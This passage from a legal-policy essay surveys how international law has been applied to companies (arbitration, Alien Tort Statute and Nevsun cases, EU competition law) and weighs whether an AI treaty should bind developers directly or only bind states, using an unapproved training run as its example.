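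States have done better when they relied on their own law. In 2017 another tribunal applied Ecuadorian law and ordered the American oil company Burlington to pay Ecuador about $42 million, mostly for environmental damage. Ecuador could prove what its law required of an oil company, whereas Argentina had no comparable standard under the right to water for how much an investor should spend.

### Suing companies in American and Canadian courts

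Victims have also asked national courts to apply international law to companies directly. In the United States they relied on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets federal courts hear foreigners' claims for wrongs "committed in violation of the law of nations". In *Jesner v. Arab Bank* (2018), about 6,000 people accused a Jordanian bank of moving money for groups that had carried out attacks in Israel and the Palestinian territories. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that victims could not sue foreign companies under the statute.

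Three of the five justices in the majority also doubted that international law makes companies liable, partly because international criminal tribunals had generally lacked power over them. The dissenters answered that international law determines which acts are forbidden and lets each country decide who can be sued for them.

In June 2026, the US Supreme Court decided *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026), in which members of the Falun Gong religious movement alleged that Cisco had helped the Chinese government persecute them by building surveillance technology. Six justices held that only Congress, not judges, may create new rights to sue for violations of international norms, and that a separate statute on torture does not cover people who only assist it. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting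 Human Rights Abuses* (2026) described the ruling as largely ending such suits against companies. The court held that the plaintiffs had no right to sue, not that Cisco had no duties under international law. For a foreigner harmed by an American AI developer, the practical result would be much the same.

Canada's Supreme Court took a different view in *Nevsun v. Araya* (2020). Eritrean workers alleged forced labour at a mine in which Nevsun, a Canadian company, held a majority stake. The judges voted five to four to let the claims based on customary international law proceed, because it was not obvious that such law excludes companies. The ruling was preliminary, and the parties settled later that year, so no court decided whether Nevsun was liable. The claims also concerned prohibitions that almost every state accepts, such as the ban on slavery, and there is no comparable custom against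 unsafe AI training.

### A treaty that does bind companies

European competition law is the best example of a treaty putting duties directly on companies. Since the Treaty of Rome of 1957, the EU's founding treaties have forbidden companies to form cartels or abuse a dominant position, and the ban applies without national legislation. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024.

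This took more than the treaty's text. Member states had created a commission to investigate and a court to hear appeals, and in 1962 they gave the Commission power to impose fines. Companies also had property and customers within the member states' reach. Few other groups of states have given shared institutions so much authority.

By contrast, Article 137 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea prohibits any "natural or juridical person" from claiming seabed minerals outside its rules. Companies have still applied to the United States, which never joined the convention, for permission to mine.

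### What a direct duty on AI developers would need

Suppose an AI treaty barred developers from starting a training run above a fixed size without an international inspectorate's approval, and OpenAI started one in Texas anyway.

Negotiators would need to provide a forum to hear cases. They could use the national courts of every party, as the oil-spill conventions do, or create a chamber with judges who understood the technology. They would also have to decide who could sue. An inspectorate would probably be a better claimant than a foreign government, which might stay silent to protect its relations with the United States. The forum would have to work quickly, because a judgment after the model was finished would come too late.

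The treaty would also need to define a precise offence and set a penalty. A fine based on worldwide turnover, like those in EU competition law, would matter even to a large company, but a developer might pay it to win a race. An order to stop the run or lock away the finished model would be more useful. The Malabo Protocol's rules on corporate knowledge could help prosecutors show that a company had deliberately ignored the limit.

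Chevron's success in avoiding the Ecuadorian judgment shows that a ruling is hard to enforce against a company without assets that courts can seize. A court in France or Japan could seize what OpenAI owns or earns there if the treaty required each party to enforce the ruling. Foreign courts would have much less to seize from a developer that mostly gives its models away or sells only at home.

The consent of the home state is the hardest condition to satisfy. Without it, other countries could apply the rule to OpenAI's business in their territory, as they already can with their own laws, but they could not send inspectors to Texas. The International Criminal Court claims jurisdiction over citizens of non-member states who commit crimes on members' territory, and the United States has responded by sanctioning the court's judges and prosecutors. Even if the United States joined the AI treaty,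 the Senate could declare the duty non-self-executing, as it did with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and American courts could not enforce it until Congress passed a law to implement it.

### What it would add to a strict duty on the state

A treaty could instead place a strict duty on the United States to prohibit unapproved runs and to answer for any that take place. If Congress passed the necessary law and officials enforced it, OpenAI would face the same prohibition as under a treaty that bound it directly. If the United States did not join, neither treaty would stop the run in Texas.

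The direct duty would matter if the United States joined the treaty and then failed to carry it out. Congress might delay the legislation, as it did for chemical inspections, or a president might tell prosecutors to hold back, as Trump did with foreign bribery. The inspectorate could still take OpenAI to court in another country without waiting for the American government. A direct duty to pay for break-ins by AI agents would also have let Australia claim its costs from OpenAI after the Medicare breach, without proving that the American government had been careless.

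However, most of this advantage comes from having an outside court. A treaty could put the duty on states and still let courts in every member country hear claims against developers, which would be easier to negotiate than a new theory of corporate obligations. Direct duties could also let a government accused of weak supervision blame the company, so the treaty would have to state that the developer's duty does not reduce the state's.

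A direct duty on companies therefore makes most sense as a supplement to the state's duty, covering a few clear prohibitions such as starting an unapproved training run or hiding a serious incident from inspectors. If negotiators could get only one of the two duties, they should prefer the strict duty on the state, since only the American authorities could enter the data centre in Texas and switch it off.
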